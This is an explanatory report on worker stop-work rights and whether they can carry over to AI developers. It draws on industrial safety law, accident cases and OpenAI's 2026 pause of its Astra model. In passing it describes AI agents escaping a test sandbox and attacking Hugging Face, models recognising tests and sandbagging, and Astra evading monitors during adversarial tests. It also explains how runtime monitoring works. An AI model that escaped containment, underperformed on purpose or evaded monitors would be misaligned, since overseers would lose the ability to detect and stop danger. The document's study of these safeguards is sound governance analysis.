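# Stop-Work Rights at AI Developers When the Danger Is Diffuse, Delayed or Non-Physical

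## What stop-work authority is and what kind of danger it assumes

Stop-work authority is a standing permission from an employer that lets workers halt a task they believe is dangerous without asking first. Oil and gas operators, construction firms, factories and research laboratories use it. For example, a labourer who sees water seeping into a trench can order everyone out before anyone has established whether the walls will hold.

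Several writers have proposed a similar power for staff at advanced AI developers. This halt right would let them order or force a stop to the training, testing, or internal or public use of an AI system because of a suspected danger. Developers already halt work on occasion. For example, OpenAI paused parts of its work on a model named Astra in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

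The trench is an easy case, though. The workers can see the water, they are the ones in danger, the walls may collapse within the hour, and the danger ends once they climb out. A danger from advanced AI may show up only in test results, do damage on another continent, build up over months, or persist in copies that the developer does not control.

### Stopping and refusing

US rules for offshore oil and gas, in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, require operators to give all personnel, including contractors, the authority to stop work "without fear of reprisal" when an imminent danger exists. Anyone who receives a stop-work order must comply immediately. Work resumes only when one designated person on the facility determines that the danger does not exist or has ended, and that person must put the decision in writing. The rules count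 significant harm to land, air or sea as a danger, along with death and serious injury.

A right to refuse is narrower than stop-work authority. It legally protects a worker who declines a dangerous task, but it does not stop others from doing it. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, lists four conditions for this protection in *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work*. First, the worker must have asked the employer to remove the danger, where possible, and the employer must have failed to do so. Second, the worker must genuinely believe that the danger is imminent. Third, a reasonable person in the worker's place would have to agree that there is a real threat of death or serious injury. Fourth, the hazard must be too urgent to wait for the regular channels, such as an inspection.

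The leading American case on refusal began in 1974, when two Whirlpool workers refused to crawl onto a screen from which a co-worker had fallen. The Supreme Court ruled on it unanimously in 1980, according to *Right to Refuse Unsafe Work*, a fact sheet from the union CWA. The right at issue covered only the two workers' own refusal and gave them no power to keep a third worker off the screen.

*Stop Work* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, gives staff different powers depending on whether they or other people are in danger. Staff who believe they face imminent danger must stop their own task and tell co-workers on the same task to stop. Staff who see other people in danger must warn them and instruct them to stop. Before a revision in March 2024, the wording was "urging" rather than instructing. If those people continue, the staff member can only report the matter to the chief safety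 officer and ask for an inspection.

*The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), describes a partial form of stop-work authority at California's oil refineries. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown. The qualified operator in charge of the unit has the power to order one.

The difference between stopping work and refusing to do it matters more in AI than on a building site. Workers who refuse to enter a trench at least protect themselves, but an AI researcher who refuses to work on a dangerous model protects nobody, because colleagues will finish the training run and any harm will fall on people outside the company. To protect those people, the researcher would need the power to stop colleagues' work as well.

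### An ordinary stop, step by step

SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory, a physics laboratory in California that answers to the US Department of Energy, has a 22-step *Stop Work Procedure* (2025), the current version of which took effect on 28 October 2025. Suppose a technician sees a colleague about to reach into an electrical cabinet that may still be live.

The technician warns anyone at risk and asks the colleague to stop, without creating another hazard. The colleague must then stop safely, "even if it is only a perceived hazard". The two discuss whether the technician was right only after the work has stopped. If the danger was not imminent and they can settle the matter themselves, the job goes on. If they are unsure, or the work plan needs changing, the colleague takes it to the supervisor, who resolves the problem and re-authorises the work.

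The procedure is longer when the danger is imminent. The supervisor calls an internal emergency number and notifies the department head. The building manager puts the equipment into a safe state, meaning that it will do no further harm if left alone, and uses locks, tags, labels and barricades to warn people who have not heard about the stop. The laboratory's director and the Department of Energy's site office are also notified. The department head follows up on any investigation, and the supervisor rewrites the hazard controls and the safety analysis for the job.

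One person can stop the job in seconds, but restarting it takes five. The department head, a safety coordinator and the chief safety officer must each sign that they are satisfied with the new controls. An associate laboratory director then authorises the restart, and the building manager releases the equipment. Anyone involved who thinks the restart is unjustified may appeal, but the appeal goes to the associate director and the chief safety officer, both of whom had to approve the restart.

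### What the procedure takes for granted

Much of SLAC's procedure relies on facts about ordinary hazards that nobody there needed to write down. It begins when somebody observes something, and for that the technician needs only a view of the cabinet and some knowledge of electricity. Judging what one sees can still be difficult. For *Imminent danger*, Eiter, Hrica and Willmer of the US occupational health institute NIOSH interviewed mine safety professionals and found that these professionals had no systematic method for mineworkers to use in deciding whether a hazard presents an imminent danger. Mineworkers can at least look at the suspect roof or machine while they decide.

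Stop-work authority also assumes that the danger is in a particular place. A spoken warning and a barricade are enough because the people at risk are within earshot and the hazard doesn't move.

SLAC also reserves its full sequence for imminent danger, which in US safety law means roughly a danger that could kill or seriously injure someone immediately, or before ordinary channels could remove it. Anything slower goes to "normal supervisory procedures", so line managers decide how far to take it. A worker can still pause the job over a slow hazard, but this does not automatically trigger the investigation and the five signatures.

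Stop-work authority assumes that stopping will remove the danger or at least keep it from getting worse, but there are known exceptions in industry. Perez explains that in a chemical plant, normal running keeps hot, pressurised and reactive substances under control, so cutting the power suddenly can cause the release that the operators feared. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order, and they know in advance both that order and what the safe end state looks like.

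People can also tell when the danger has gone. The five signatories at SLAC can have someone test the cabinet and confirm that it is de-energized. NIST's chief safety officer lifts a written order once the danger has been eliminated and is unlikely to recur, a standard that makes sense only if somebody can check both conditions. Easy checking also limits the disruption from a mistaken stop, which may be why SLAC can have people stop work for a hazard that is only perceived.

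### How developers train, test and release a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its developer starts with pre-training, in which thousands of specialised chips process a vast quantity of text and other data, adjusting billions of numbers until the model predicts that data well. Those numbers are the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. In post-training, the developer turns this raw predictor into a useful model, improves it in particular fields and adds safety features.

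During and after training, staff run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluation might test whether the model can break into a computer network, or whether it could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Many developers have set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards or a halt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy in which one developer promises to halt further development if a model passes certain benchmark scores before the company has adequate tests for dangerous capabilities.

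AI developers usually use a finished model inside the company before releasing it to the public. Staff use it to write software and speed up their own research, often as an agent, which is a model that carries out tasks by itself with access to tools, files and networks. The developer may then release the model as either hosted or open-weight. A hosted model runs on the computers of the developer or a partner, which can withdraw access. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and nobody can withdraw access to it afterwards.

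A model can be dangerous well before release. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that a thief could steal the weights of a model used only internally, that the developer's own staff could misuse it, and that a sufficiently powerful model might copy itself off the company's hardware before training finished. These dangers may differ from that of the live cabinet in four ways.

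- Staff may know of the danger only from tests. A model that could help to make a pathogen looks, to the person at the keyboard, exactly like one that could not. The tests are fallible as well. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can tell testing from real use and may deliberately underperform.
- The harm may be slow, or the sum of many small steps. Among the ways a stop can fail, Perez includes an ordinary assistant that drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time, so that no single step warrants a stop.
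- The harm may happen somewhere else. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, some 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and Perez reports that OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents.
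- The danger may survive in copies. If outsiders hold the weights, the developer can switch off every machine it owns and the model will go on running elsewhere.

One incident can combine several of these. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic as early as May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. A stop-work rule would have been of little use to them in May, because they did not know the traffic was a warning sign.

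### Proposals to bring the authority to AI developers

The idea surfaced in 2023 in a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* examined a common plan for developing AI safely, in which a company uses weaker AI to work out how to control stronger AI and pauses whenever the next model would be too dangerous. The post argued that a company would really pause only if everyone with any power in it, including engineers, treated being "ready to stop" as a primary part of the job.

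The post openly described the obstacles. The warning signs are subtle, and people are slow to notice anything that would force them to abandon a major plan. Staff who disagree with a pause can take what they know to a less careful competitor. In the comments, one reader mentioned stop-work authority by name and asked whether leading AI laboratories could adopt something similar in spirit. Someone replied that they welcomed the idea but thought it was several steps away.

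Hastings-Woodhouse turned this idea into a procedure for a hypothetical setting in which the US government has taken over the development of AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks) and runs it as a single project. Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could immediately halt a training run if they suspected "extreme and imminent risks". The request would go through one designated colleague, with senior staff taking turns in the role. Whoever held the role would stay away from the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

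The halt would need more senior approval the longer it lasted. Those who called it would have to send a written justification to the project's compliance and risk teams within, for example, an hour. If the threat looked credible, the matter would go to the project's board and a senior government official a few hours later, and the board would make the final decision on whether to resume.

Two industrial models support the proposal. One is the cord on Toyota's production lines, which any worker who suspects a fault in quality or safety may pull to stop the line while staff deal with the problem. The other is the stop-work programme used in construction and manufacturing. Hastings-Woodhouse applies this second model cautiously, because existing US law would at most let an individual contractor refuse to work, not halt a whole project, and what counts as a reasonable belief in danger would be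 open to dispute.

Someone could also sabotage the project by stopping it under the guise of safety. A milder design would only let staff request a pause, and the compliance or risk team would have to review the request quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse still calls the power to stop work immediately the most risk-averse choice, because nobody can yet rule out a loss of control that unfolds within hours or minutes.

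The proposal keeps many features of stop-work authority on building sites. The trigger for a halt is still an imminent risk, although crossing a capability threshold set in advance would also qualify. The halt applies to a training run on the project's own computers. The weakest part is the procedure for resuming work, which could leave a halt easy to start but with no obvious way to end. The technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going ahead is safe, and Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet build a full one for models much more advanced than those of 2025.

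Rosenbacke and colleagues want each existing AI developer to state publicly who inside it can stop the training or deployment of a frontier system, rather than only recommend a stop or ask for a delay. They regard a stop authority that nobody has ever used or tested as "a claim, not a fact". They draw on Toyota's cord mainly for the rule that nobody may punish the worker who pulls it. In their scheme, an outside supervisor would know who had objected to a decision but the public would not, so that a junior employee could object without suffering for it.

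### Four questions about any stop

Perez offers a way to analyze such proposals. He argues that a stop is an institutional practice and that the familiar image of a red button hides most of it. He asks four questions about any arrangement for stopping something: what can be stopped, and how quickly and safely; who may stop it; what evidence justifies a stop; and whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting one.

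Perez's simplest case is the emergency button beside an escalator, and even that can go unused. Before dawn on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person that July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Riders had the same button and the same permission to press it both times. Two incidents prove little, but they fit Perez's view that a button is only part of what it takes to stop a machine.

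At the far end of his range are AI agents. The table condenses his comparison.

| Question | Escalator button | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| What can be stopped? | One machine, immediately and in general safely | One site among several; activity may continue at the others, the agent may work around the halt, and effects already produced remain |
| Who may stop it? | Anyone present, with penalties for misuse | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each stop a part; nobody can stop the whole |
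| On what evidence? | A hazard visible as it happens | Largely the company's own judgement, on evidence that the system itself may corrupt |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Any passer-by's | Fragments that developer, deployer and user hold separately |

The contrast is sharpest for agents that are already deployed. During a training run, a single company may control the computers, the staff and the only copy of the weights, so the first two rows look much more like the escalator. The last two rows are no better than for deployed agents, because the people present still have to rely on test results that few of them can interpret and that the model may be able to distort.

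Perez also had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 he retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and agents. Because the harm in these incidents was already visible enough for somebody to report, we can learn little from them about a danger that so far exists only as an evaluation score.

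Stop-work authority is a bundle of separate rules, so an AI developer can adopt some and not others. Protection from reprisal can apply wherever and whenever the harm would occur, while a barricade needs a physical location. The other rules fall between these two. They set what triggers a stop, how near the harm must be, how much work the stop covers and when it can be lifted. The question for each rule is whether it depends on the danger being visible, local and imminent.

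## Halting on a test result instead of a visible danger

People can't see a chemical overheating inside a steel vessel or feel a dose of radiation as it arrives, so industries with hazards like these stop work based on measurements. They did so long before anyone tested an AI model for dangerous abilities, and an AI developer that halts over an evaluation score would be following an established practice. The harder questions are how well people act on readings and who gets to act on them.

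### Readings that already stop work

In a chemical plant, the stop is often automatic. Engineers work out the pressure at which a vessel could burst and set two limits below it. At the lower limit, an alarm gives an operator time to correct the fault. At the upper limit, a separate safety system automatically closes valves or cuts the feed. Engineers set this limit low enough to allow for instrument error and the time the valves take to close. A single faulty sensor could shut the plant unnecessarily or fail to shut it, so many plants use three sensors and shut down when any two read above the limit.

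Such a trip works because people settle the difficult questions beforehand. Engineers choose the limit when no batch is half finished and no supervisor is waiting for an answer. The gauge also directly measures the pressure that could burst the vessel, and anyone who doubts the gauge can check it against a known pressure.

US medical radiation work relies more on a person. Section 35.24 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a hospital or clinic licensed to use radioactive material to appoint a radiation safety officer. Management must give the officer enough authority, time, resources and "organizational freedom" to identify safety problems, stop unsafe operations and check that staff have fixed the problems. The officer does not have to show that anyone is in imminent danger. A nurse or technician may not know that a room is contaminated until somebody takes a reading,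 so the regulation guarantees the power to stop work to a specialist who knows what the readings mean. A hospital may extend that power to others, but this section does not require it to.

### Warnings that people explained away

A reading helps only if people believe it. In November 2014, operators at DuPont's pesticide plant in La Porte, Texas, were trying to clear a blocked pipe that carried methyl mercaptan, a highly toxic liquid. When the blockage gave way, the chemical ran through open valves into pipes meant for waste gas. The pressure there rose and alarms sounded. Those pipes often collected liquid, which staff routinely drained by hand, and the night shift took the high pressure for the same problem. When workers opened the drains, the chemical escaped inside an enclosed building and killed three operators and a shift supervisor, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's 2019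 report.

The alarms at La Porte correctly indicated high pressure, which had two possible causes. The staff had dealt with the less dangerous one many times, and their usual remedy for it exposed them to the more dangerous one.

The crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had a reading that was harder to misread. On 20 April 2010 they were preparing to leave a well in the Gulf of Mexico that contractors had sealed with cement. To check the seal, they lowered the pressure inside the well below that of the surrounding rock. If the cement was holding, the pressure would stay down. The national commission that investigated the disaster reported in 2011 that the crew bled off the pressure in the drill pipe three times, and that it climbed again each time, finally to 1,400 pounds per square inch.

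One crew member attributed this to a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid higher up was supposedly pressing on the pipe and distorting the reading. The crew repeated the test on a second, smaller pipe, saw no flow for half an hour, and declared that the well had passed, even though the drill pipe pressure was still 1,400 psi. Within two hours the well blew out, and eleven people died.

The commission found that no regulation or written industry standard explained how to run this test or interpret its result. The crew therefore had to decide what a number meant without an agreed limit, while holding up an expensive rig. They had permission to stop, since both BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, had stop-work policies. Investigators from the federal offshore regulator listed the failure to stop work after several warnings as a contributing cause.

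A limit agreed in advance would have made the reading harder to dismiss. It would not have helped with a danger that nobody had thought to measure. Even with a limit, people can dispute what the instruments missed, as workers did over air readings at Hanford, a former nuclear weapons site in Washington State.

### Who may shut down a refinery

California's refinery rule, section 5189.1 of title 8 of the state's regulations, covers dangers of this kind. Any employee may recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator may order one. Both powers apply to a "process safety hazard", meaning a hazard of the process that could cause death, serious harm or a major incident such as a large fire or toxic release. Any employee, including a contractor's, may also refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm.

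Open authority may narrow once it takes expertise to see the danger. Perez argues more broadly that the rules about stopping grow more elaborate as hazards become harder to recognise and fewer people have the knowledge needed to intervene. A refinery fits this pattern, since a pipe fitter can see a leak but may not know whether a rising temperature three units away is normal.

Two things weaken the inference, though. First, a refinery, like a chemical plant, is dangerous to stop in the wrong order, so California may have reserved the power for the operator because the process is hard to stop safely, rather than because the hazard is hard to see. Second, in 2013, three years after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, US offshore regulators required operators to give stop-work authority to everyone on board, although most people on a rig cannot interpret a pressure test.

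The offshore rule lets anyone stop work, but only when the danger is imminent, while the California refinery rule also covers hazards that are not imminent but lets fewer people order a stop. An AI developer could combine the two by letting any employee halt work over an obvious emergency, such as an agent attacking an outside company's computers, and letting a smaller group halt it over a worrying test result.

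The danger of stopping is a weaker reason to let only a small group halt work at an AI developer than at a refinery. Pausing a training run costs money and delays the work, but it does not release anything toxic, and staff can usually resume from a saved copy of the model. If the group has to be small, the better reason is that few people can judge the test result.

### From an evaluation to a halt

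An AI developer needs more steps than a chemical plant does to link a test result to the danger that would justify halting work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy under which the company tested its model Astra, sets out such steps.

OpenAI restricts its policy to severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The policy's main categories also cover only harm that would be immediate or irreversible, so harm that is both slow and reversible has no threshold. A model reaches the highest threshold for cyberattacks, called Critical, if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal.

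Staff can't responsibly test whether a model could attack a power grid by setting it loose on one, so they use a stand-in. This is often a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text. Scores can change quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76 per cent for a newer model that November. Unlike a pressure gauge, which reads continuously, these tests are run at intervals, so a model could cross a threshold between two of them.

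To get a meaningful score, staff try to get the model to perform as well as it can, using its strongest settings, the best supporting software and a version that rarely refuses requests. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound because someone may later find a better way to use the same model.

The company also decides in advance what score would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. Passing that score does not automatically stop anything. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, which considers all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. The panel can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper tests. It then recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

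This last step is closer to the pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon than to an automatic trip, since a group of people has to agree on what a number means. On the rig, people treated doubt as a reason to carry on, whereas OpenAI's approach treats it as a reason for precaution. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that some tests can help to rule out a dangerous ability, but that a high score does not prove that the model has it. The company has therefore sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out the ability, even without direct evidence of it.

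### What OpenAI halted in August 2026

OpenAI applied this approach to Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had run the tests over the previous few days and reached its conclusion the night before, with the help of expert assessments. Astra had not taken part in the July attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI was acting on what the model might be able to do, before it had harmed anyone. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

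Under the policy, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The pause it announced on 7 August was narrower, covering only internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. Those controls included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the model weights.

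Other pauses overlapped with this one, and the test result was not the main reason for all of them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It gives both the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, ties the two-week pause specifically to the attack. The pause was therefore mainly a response to an incident, which raises different problems about when to resume. The table separates the events.

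| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI had concluded | What it stopped or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | Its agents had broken out of a test | Paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks |
| 7 August | Astra might be Critical | Paused Astra activities that fell short of the new security controls |
| 18 August | Astra might be Critical | Kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, along with many Astra and cyber workloads; smaller-scale training continued |
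| 28 August | Its new requirements for the largest run were in place | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical, and its safeguards were sufficient for release | Still held back some smaller experimental runs |
| 3 September | Astra was ready for release | Released it as GPT-6 Astra |

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads it. A strict reader could object that the company promised to halt development but paused only parts of it. OpenAI could answer that the promise applied to a model that had reached the Critical level, and that in August Astra had only possibly done so. By the time the company confirmed the level, it had chosen its safeguards and judged them good enough, so on that reading the condition for lifting a halt was already met and the full halt never took effect.

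The wording allows the second reading, which is a weakness in the promise. OpenAI chose the threshold, ran the tests and decided which safeguards would end a halt. In 2025 it expected to update the policy before any of its models reached the Critical level. Yet it was still rewriting the policy on 18 August, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported, eleven days after concluding that a model might have reached that level. Engineers at a plant usually decide what a trip should do before the pressure reaches the limit.

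*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed a much blunter rule. Whenever a model failed a set of tests for dangerous abilities, its developer would stop training it, stop developing and releasing similar models, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research. Other developers would be told of the result and pause similar work. Nothing on that scale followed the Astra result. In February 2026, Anthropic had dropped an earlier commitment to pause, arguing that the world could be less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic held a week after OpenAI's announcement that its own most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in its latest report were followed.

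Still, the episode shows that a developer can stop valuable work over a test result without waiting for harm. The developer stopped within a day of reaching a conclusion that it openly described as uncertain. It remains unclear how much work such a result should stop.

### Where a score can mislead

The evidence that later settled Astra's status shows how much work it can take to draw a conclusion from a test score. OpenAI first ran the model on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100 per cent. But the flaws were public, so the answers might have been in its training data. Staff built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, all in V8, the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed its predecessor on these, and during the test it found and used two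 other flaws that nobody had reported.

Experts then directed it at a hardened browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks, one of which ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. By this stage the test was very close to the danger it stood in for. OpenAI did not yet have all of this evidence on 7 August. If it had waited for certainty before pausing anything, it would have lost more than three weeks.

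In biology, tests are much further removed from the danger they stand in for. A model may be tested on troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, while the danger is that an amateur will carry one out. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, one level below Critical, covers models that give novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical weapons. In June 2025, as its models approached this level, the company set out plans for stronger safeguards. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. But access to AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

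The safeguards may still have been necessary. Only 5.2 per cent of the people with AI help completed the whole set, against 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet, and with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Someone planning an attack might also have more time, more skill or a newer model. But the trial does show that good answers from a model may not lead to good laboratory work, so a halt triggered by such answers could be a false alarm.

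Trials like this one are too slow to serve as triggers for a halt. By the time Hong and colleagues published, developers had already replaced the models in the trial. In practice, a developer has to choose between a quick proxy test that may exaggerate the danger and a realistic trial whose results come too late for the model it tested.

Alaga and Schuett argue that the score that triggers a pause should be high because pausing is so disruptive, but that if it is too high, a dangerous model will pass. They leave open how to strike the balance. A plant's engineers face the same trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers, but they can calculate when steel will fail, whereas nobody can calculate the score at which a model becomes able to help cause a catastrophe. For harm that accumulates, the trigger may have to be a running count instead of a single score.

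Unlike a pressure vessel under inspection, a model can also sometimes recognise that it is being tested. It could then behave better than it otherwise would, or hide an ability by deliberately doing badly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade the systems monitoring it, the model could underperform in tests without detection. These tests were deliberately adversarial, so they don't show that Astra does this of its own accord.

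A developer can put more trust in a test result that shows a dangerous ability than in one that shows none, because a model can hide an ability but cannot fake a working attack on a hardened browser. The same applies to tests of behaviour. In simulations modelled on the Hugging Face attack, Astra's predecessor tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI offered this as evidence of better alignment while preparing the release. Six days after the release, it expanded its warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable, partly because models can recognise tests.

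Test results are thus better grounds for starting a halt than for refusing one. This fits a rule that a developer pauses when it cannot rule out a danger, but only if a low score alone is not enough to rule it out. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a developer can respond to a model that deliberately underperforms by finding a test method that overcomes the underperformance, or by assuming that the model is as capable as a cautious upper estimate. The second option would lead to more halts, and more of them would be mistaken.

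### Who can tell

Everyone at the edge of a trench can see water in it, but test results at an AI developer go to a small group first. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group received a report on a model's abilities, and other employees could request a summary, with limits for highly sensitive information. Employees could also report suspected breaches of the policy. The company promised to investigate these reports, but the framework gave employees no power to stop the work while it did so.

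The experts in OpenAI's advisory group could only make recommendations, like ordinary employees in a California refinery, and senior leaders made the decision. A refinery gives the power to stop work to the qualified person closest to the instruments, and a hospital must give it to its radiation safety officer. OpenAI's framework gave it to people further from the test results, who are also responsible for the company's schedule and revenue.

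OpenAI has moved closer to the industrial pattern in how it handles dangers that appear while a model is running. In the monitoring system it described in August, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff from the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

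A rule like this might have helped at La Porte, where the familiar explanation was enough for the work to continue. OpenAI's on-call staff are supposed to stop unless they can prove the innocent explanation. How well this protects depends on how strictly they interpret "conclusively", particularly after a run of false alarms. It also depends on the monitors detecting something, and Astra could sometimes evade them when researchers asked it to carry out sabotage.

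A halt right at an AI developer could therefore keep a central feature of industrial safety by letting people stop work because of a reading, without waiting for an injury. Unlike on a building site, though, the developer cannot assume that anyone present can tell when there is a danger. An engineer maintaining the computers for a training run cannot tell from that work how well the model can hack. If the developer gives that engineer the power to halt the run but withholds the test results, the engineer can use it only on a hunch or a colleague's word.

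Ordinary staff could still do part of the job if the developer set a firm limit in advance and showed them the result. Without understanding how a model exploits a browser, they could see that training was continuing even though the score had passed the limit or nobody had run the required test. OpenAI's framework gave them no such limit to check, because its thresholds were only indicative and the final decision was a matter of judgement. A developer could make the first pause automatic and use judgement only to decide when to resume, though it would then stop for some scores that turn out to mean nothing.

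## When the harm comes long after the decision

A test result can show that a model is dangerous without showing when it will hurt anyone. Timing matters because most stop-work rules apply in full only to imminent danger. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that could help someone make a poison, a year may pass before anybody misuses it, so the harm is not imminent in the everyday sense. But lawmakers have been writing rules about slow harms such as cancer and kidney damage for decades, and those rules differ on what has to be imminent.

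### Two times in the American definition

Under the US statute quoted by OSHA, a danger is imminent if one could reasonably expect it to kill or seriously injure someone "immediately or before the imminence of such danger can be eliminated" by ordinary enforcement. An inspector therefore has to compare how soon the harm may come with how long ordinary enforcement takes, so "imminent" has no fixed length. A cracked wall that may fall in ten days is an imminent danger if ordinary enforcement takes a month, but may not be if it takes a day.

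The ordinary procedure is usually slow. An inspector issues a citation with a deadline for fixing the hazard, the employer has 15 working days to contest it, and an employer who contests it in good faith can generally leave the hazard unfixed until the dispute ends. Even when the danger is imminent, the inspector can't close the site. OSHA's inspection rules require the inspector to warn the workers and the employer and to recommend that the agency ask a court to order the employer to remove the danger.

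OSHA's guidance on health hazards requires the threat to be immediate, but the harm can come later. Exposure to a toxic substance counts if it will shorten life or substantially reduce physical or mental efficiency, and this harm "does not have to happen immediately". For example, a worker whose employer sends them to strip old insulation this afternoon will breathe asbestos today and may develop cancer thirty years later. The threat is immediate because the exposure is about to happen, and nobody can be sure of preventing the illness unless they act before then.

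A safety course from NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, reconciles the two differently. It describes exposure as causing "immediate and irreversible harm" that may not be apparent yet, so only the symptoms are delayed. That may be true of some poisons, but it would not help an AI developer, because publishing model weights does no hidden damage to anybody on the day. A halt right for such cases has to rest on the first explanation, in which the harm itself comes much later but the chance to prevent it comes now.

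### What has to be near in other countries

Safe Work Australia's *Model WHS Bill* (2025), the template for most of Australia's workplace safety laws, lets workers stop work over a reasonable concern about a serious risk to their health or safety "emanating from an immediate or imminent exposure to a hazard". Because "immediate or imminent" describes the exposure, the illness can come at any time. Unions Tasmania's *The Right to Cease or Refuse Unsafe Work* accordingly lists asbestos alongside live wires and falls from a height.

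The model law also includes a limited version of the American comparison. A trained health and safety representative may direct colleagues in the same work group to stop, but must normally consult the employer and try to settle the matter first. According to SafeWork SA's *Stopping unsafe work*, the representative may skip that step when there is "no time to consult", but must consult as soon as practicable afterwards. A slow hazard leaves time to consult unless the exposure is about to begin.

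Canada has repeatedly changed how federal labour law defines the danger that justifies refusing work. The right to refuse in federal workplaces required "imminent danger", according to the law firm Hicks Morley, until Parliament removed the word "imminent" in the 1980s. McCarthy Tétrault's *Unsafe Work Refusals Narrower After October 31 for Federal Workers* quotes the definition in force until 31 October 2014, which covered injury or illness "whether or not" it followed immediately after exposure, and included exposure "likely to result in a chronic illness". The *Canada Labour Code* (1985) now defines danger as something that one could reasonably expect to pose "an imminent or serious threat" to the life or health of anyone exposed to it before the hazard can be corrected or the activity altered.

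Unions called the change a dangerous roll-back. The government's guidance, *Definition of "Danger"* (2014), says it was meant to make the definition clearer and simpler. The Workers Health & Safety Centre, a Canadian training body, worried about the removal of the reference to chronic illness, but noted official advice that a threat to "life or health" still includes illness.

The new definition of danger covers an imminent "or" serious threat, and an appeals officer concluded that these are two distinct forms of danger, Hicks Morley reports. Decisions under that definition have treated an imminent threat as minutes or hours away and a serious threat as anything from days to years away, so a worker can still refuse work over a slow hazard if the illness would be grave enough. Convention 155 of the International Labour Organization, adopted in 1981, uses "and" instead. It protects workers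 who leave a situation they reasonably believe presents an "imminent and serious danger" to their life or health.

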